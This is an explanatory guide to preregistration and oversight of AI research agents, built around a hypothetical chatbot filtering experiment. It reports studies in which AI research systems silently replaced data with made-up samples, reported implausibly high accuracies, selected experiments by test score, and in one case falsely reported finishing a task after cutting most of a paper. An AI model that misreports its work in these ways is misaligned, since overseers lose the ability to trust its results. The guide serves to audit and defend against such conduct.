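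The filtering team can give the agent a separate set of questions for pilots and lock the 1,500 test questions away for a single final test.

### Registering for a model nobody has yet

P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. Reserved data offers less protection against it when a language model is the measuring instrument. A researcher can keep rewording the prompt until the model labels the data as desired, and the registered prompt may then bias the labels on new data in the same way.

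Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering an analysis to be run on a model that nobody can use yet. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, then registers it along with rules for which future models qualify. The result that counts is the one from the first qualifying model to be released. The rules might name certain model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. They must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies, and they should state what happens if the model's answers are unreadable.

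Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. They tried 11 setups on 20 models from four companies, varying the prompt, the sampling settings and whether items were given one at a time or in batches. In the first task, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. Public chatbots did not exist then, so the true share of AI reviews was presumably zero, and a setup counted as a hack if the model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the second, models read people's food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so a setup counted as a hack if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

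A setup that hacked one model usually failed on the next one released, in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) with the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) with the diaries. Thomas and colleagues followed their own advice and registered the experiment on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven setups that had hacked the previous model failed on it.

Most of the hacks were weak, however. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31% of trials, so if the models had been guessing about the diaries, about 69% of the hacks would have disappeared with the next model. That is close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues found. A result on 100 diaries must reach 59% to be significant in a one-sided test, and only two did. The study is therefore good evidence that a new model filters out lucky results, but weaker evidence about prompts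 that strongly bias one model, since these might bias the next one too.

A researcher could try to get around the rule by choosing the most hackable setup or by registering for only one company's models. Both reduced the protection somewhat, but it remained at least 60% with the most hackable setup and at least 50% with one company's models, though some of the single-company samples were very small. Real effects held up about as well on the next model as when the researchers measured them again on the same one. Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not have worked, because four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one setup that hacked them.

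The average wait for the next model was about two weeks, which is a modest delay for an important result. The filtering team can't use this method for its main test, because its brief specifies the chatbot's base model and people will mark the answers. The team could use the method for an exploratory analysis with an AI judge, by registering the judge's prompt and running it on the next suitable model.

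Someone could also register dozens of setups privately and later reveal only the one that worked. According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate registrations, and OSF makes registrations public after a fixed period. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central repository for preregistering all AI-generated hypotheses. This would keep a record of failed ideas, which published papers mostly omit. But if an agent registered 1,000 false hypotheses, about 50 would pass a test at the 5% level, so readers would need to see how many hypotheses each agent had registered as well as which ones succeeded.

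### A project that fingerprinted its plans

A team can also commit to a plan without publishing it immediately. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, studied why a small, fast program plays a shooting game worse in real time than the scripted player it learned from. AI agents proposed and criticised the designs, wrote the code, launched the runs and drafted the analyses. Before a registered experiment began, the researchers froze its plan and computed a hash, a short string of characters that would be different if even one comma in the plan changed.

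The plans included numerical rules for judging results. For example, when the researchers retrained the program, they would call the result a failure if it did not beat the original, and a strong success only if, among other conditions, it came within 2 percentage points of the scripted player's accuracy. Anything else was a partial success, which is what they recorded. A later analysis of 29 games found a remaining gap of about zero, which on its own would have supported a strong success, but the researchers kept the verdict of partial success because larger samples still showed a gap.

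The researchers also published a list of all 28 studies in the project, including failed and withdrawn ones. In one study, they tried to replay recorded games exactly. Their plan required at least 90% of the replays to match, but none of the 150 did, so they did not use the results as evidence. In another, they withheld the results of 1,500 games because of an outside service's terms of use. They had committed in their plan to reporting those results whatever they were, and they acknowledge this as a departure.

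Readers can also use the list to check the paper's statement that the researchers froze the plan for every experiment in advance. Three of the 28 studies have no frozen plan, and they account for 22% of the games played. All three were side investigations, so this hardly affects the main findings, but readers could not have learned it from the summary in the paper.

A matching hash proves that a plan has not changed since the hash was computed, but it doesn't prove when that was. Shin and colleagues will release the full plans when a journal publishes the paper, and until then readers have to trust the researchers' dates. A team that wants to keep its plan private can send the hash to someone outside the project on the day of approval. The team should also compute hashes of the code and data files, as Shin and colleagues did in a later study. Each session in that study began with a check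 that the code and the program's weights had not changed.

Other checks caught mistakes that a hash can't reveal. Software compared each number in the paper with the logged results. When the researchers asked an AI agent to typeset the paper, it cut the text from 7,545 words to about 1,100 and reported that it had finished, and a word count revealed the missing text. The researchers didn't have a comparison project without these measures, so they can't show how much the measures improved the research.

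### Which changes need approval during the run

Some changes are unavoidable once an experiment starts, and an agent that had to ask about every one would get little done. The important changes are those that could affect the result or what it means.

| Kind of change | Example in the filtering experiment | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only how the work gets done | Restarting a crashed job from a saved copy, or running jobs in a different order | The agent makes the change and logs it |
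| Could affect the result or its meaning | Dropping questions, changing a training setting or rewording the marking instructions | The agent stops and requests an amendment |
| Leaves the study unable to answer its question | The locked questions have leaked into the training data, or no money is left for the main comparison | The agent stops, and the overseer ends the study or asks for a new plan |

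When the computer interrupted a training job, Shin and colleagues restarted it from saved data before anyone had evaluated the new program. They had also hoped to save time by running three evaluations at once, and had decided in advance how closely the results must match those of single runs. The scripted player should have hit 86% to 89% of its shots but hit only 53% to 58%, so they froze an addendum to the plan and ran the evaluations one at a time. They withdrew another study before it began because they had found a better design.

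A plan can avoid some amendments by including rules for foreseeable problems. Vaccaro gives the example of a pilot in which a model gets less than 20% of the answers right. If the plan states how much extra context to add in that case, the agent can add it without asking. The filtering plan could similarly include a rule that the agent switches to a harder set of questions if the unfiltered chatbot gives false answers less than 10% of the time in the pilot.

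An amendment should record the change, the reason, the date, who approved it and which results anyone had seen by then. The last item matters most. If the team drops 38 badly worded questions before anyone has marked an answer, the decision can't depend on which model those questions favour. If the agent proposes dropping them after the filter has narrowly missed its 3-point threshold, it may be right that the questions are bad, but the team can no longer rule out that the agent looked for bad questions because of the result. In that case, the agent should report the original analysis first, followed by the new one, labelled as exploratory.

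Bug fixes need the same care because people and agents tend to look harder for errors after a disappointing result. The bugs they find will therefore more often be ones that hurt the method they favour. If the agent repairs code that both conditions use, it should rerun both. The overseer can also have the agent check the code just as thoroughly after a welcome result.

### What logs and code reveal

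A finished paper does not reliably show whether an agent followed its plan. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah showed this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, which tested two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four hidden faults. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a secret rule, so that neither system could have been trained on it.

They first looked at how the systems chose test datasets. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four on the list, regardless of how the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18.0% of the time when it saw only the datasets' names, but 47.1% when it also saw the best previous scores, which were higher on easy datasets.

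The second possible fault was using test data during training. Neither system did this, but both sometimes replaced the data they were given with a smaller sample or with made-up data. Agent Laboratory did so in two of 20 runs, and neither of the resulting papers mentioned it. The AI Scientist v2 did so in five of 20. In four of those five runs, it reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, although the real data contained deliberately wrong labels that should have limited even a perfect method to 70% or 80%.

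The systems also handled metrics unreliably when Luo and colleagues provided two equally valid ones. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric came first in the instructions, and The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs, substituting its own measures. The researchers found no sign that either system was choosing whichever metric looked better.

The fourth fault was choosing which experiment to report by its test score, which is a form of p-hacking. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on the training and validation data. They then swapped the test scores so that the worst experiment had the best score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst experiment before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory picked it 1% of the time before the swap and 10% afterwards.

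An AI auditor was given 200 projects for each of these faults, half of them faulty, to test whether a reviewer could detect the fault. The auditor was told which fault to look for.

| What the auditor received | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did about as well as chance. Logs and code helped most in detecting leaked test data, where correct verdicts rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. But false alarms were common even with everything available. If 30 of 100 projects were faulty, this auditor would catch about 23 of them and also flag 21 of the 70 sound ones, so a person would still have to check each warning. Newer models have long since surpassed Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers planted some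 of the faults by hand, which may have made them easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Outsiders often can't make this check. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code and 71% had public prompts, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs that would let someone retrace a run. For 67%, the developers disclosed how they selected the results they reported. The 67% figure is uncertain because a second person who classified ten of the systems from their abstracts agreed with the first on only six. A team overseeing its own agent is better placed because it can require complete logging before the work starts.

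RegCheck, a tool by Jamie Cummins and colleagues, uses a language model to help compare a study's registration with the resulting paper. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the exclusions, and the tool finds the relevant passages in both documents so that a person can judge whether they match. This comparison would catch a paper that openly reports a different sample, but it would miss the undisclosed substitutions that Luo and colleagues found, because a paper that wrongly reports using the planned data will match the plan.

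The overseer therefore has to compare the plan with the logs as well as with the paper. Much of this needs no AI. A short program can count the questions, check that the question file's hash hasn't changed, and list any jobs that aren't in the plan. It should take its list of expected experiments from the approved plan, since the agent's own schedule may leave some out.

### A record for the filtering experiment

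Suppose the filtering experiment has finished. The random-subset model gave false answers to 20% of the questions and the filtered model to 16%. The completed record might look like this:

| Approved | What was run | Reason | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 locked questions | 1,462 questions | The agent found near-copies of 38 in the training dialogues. The overseer approved the amendment before anyone marked an answer. | The claim covers 1,462 questions. The confidence interval barely changes. |
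| One uninterrupted training run per model | The filtered model's run stopped and resumed from a saved copy | A processor failed. The agent logged the restart. | None, as both models completed the same number of steps |
| Answers with a similar number of statements | 11 statements on average for the random-subset model and 10 for the filtered one | The length instruction worked less well on the filtered model. Nobody noticed until after the marking. | "Of similar length" has to go |
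| People mark every answer without knowing the model | As approved | – | None |
| One primary comparison | The agent also compared the models by subject and found a larger fall on health questions | The agent added this after seeing the results | Exploratory, and not part of the claim |

The difference in length is the only departure that seriously weakens the claim. If 2% of statements are false, cutting the average answer from 11 statements to 10 lowers the rate of false answers from about 19.9% to 18.3%. Shorter answers could therefore account for about 1.6 of the 4 points. The full difference meets the 3-point threshold in the brief, but the remaining 2.4 points would not. The team could report the result this way:

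"On 1,462 factual questions, this chatbot gave false answers 4 percentage points less often (95% confidence interval 2 to 6) after training on the 60,000 dialogues this filter selected than after training on 60,000 chosen at random. Its answers also contained about 9% fewer statements, which could explain roughly 1.6 points of the difference."

If the decision depends on whether the filter does more than shorten the answers, the team can write a new set of questions, enforce the length more strictly and register a second test.
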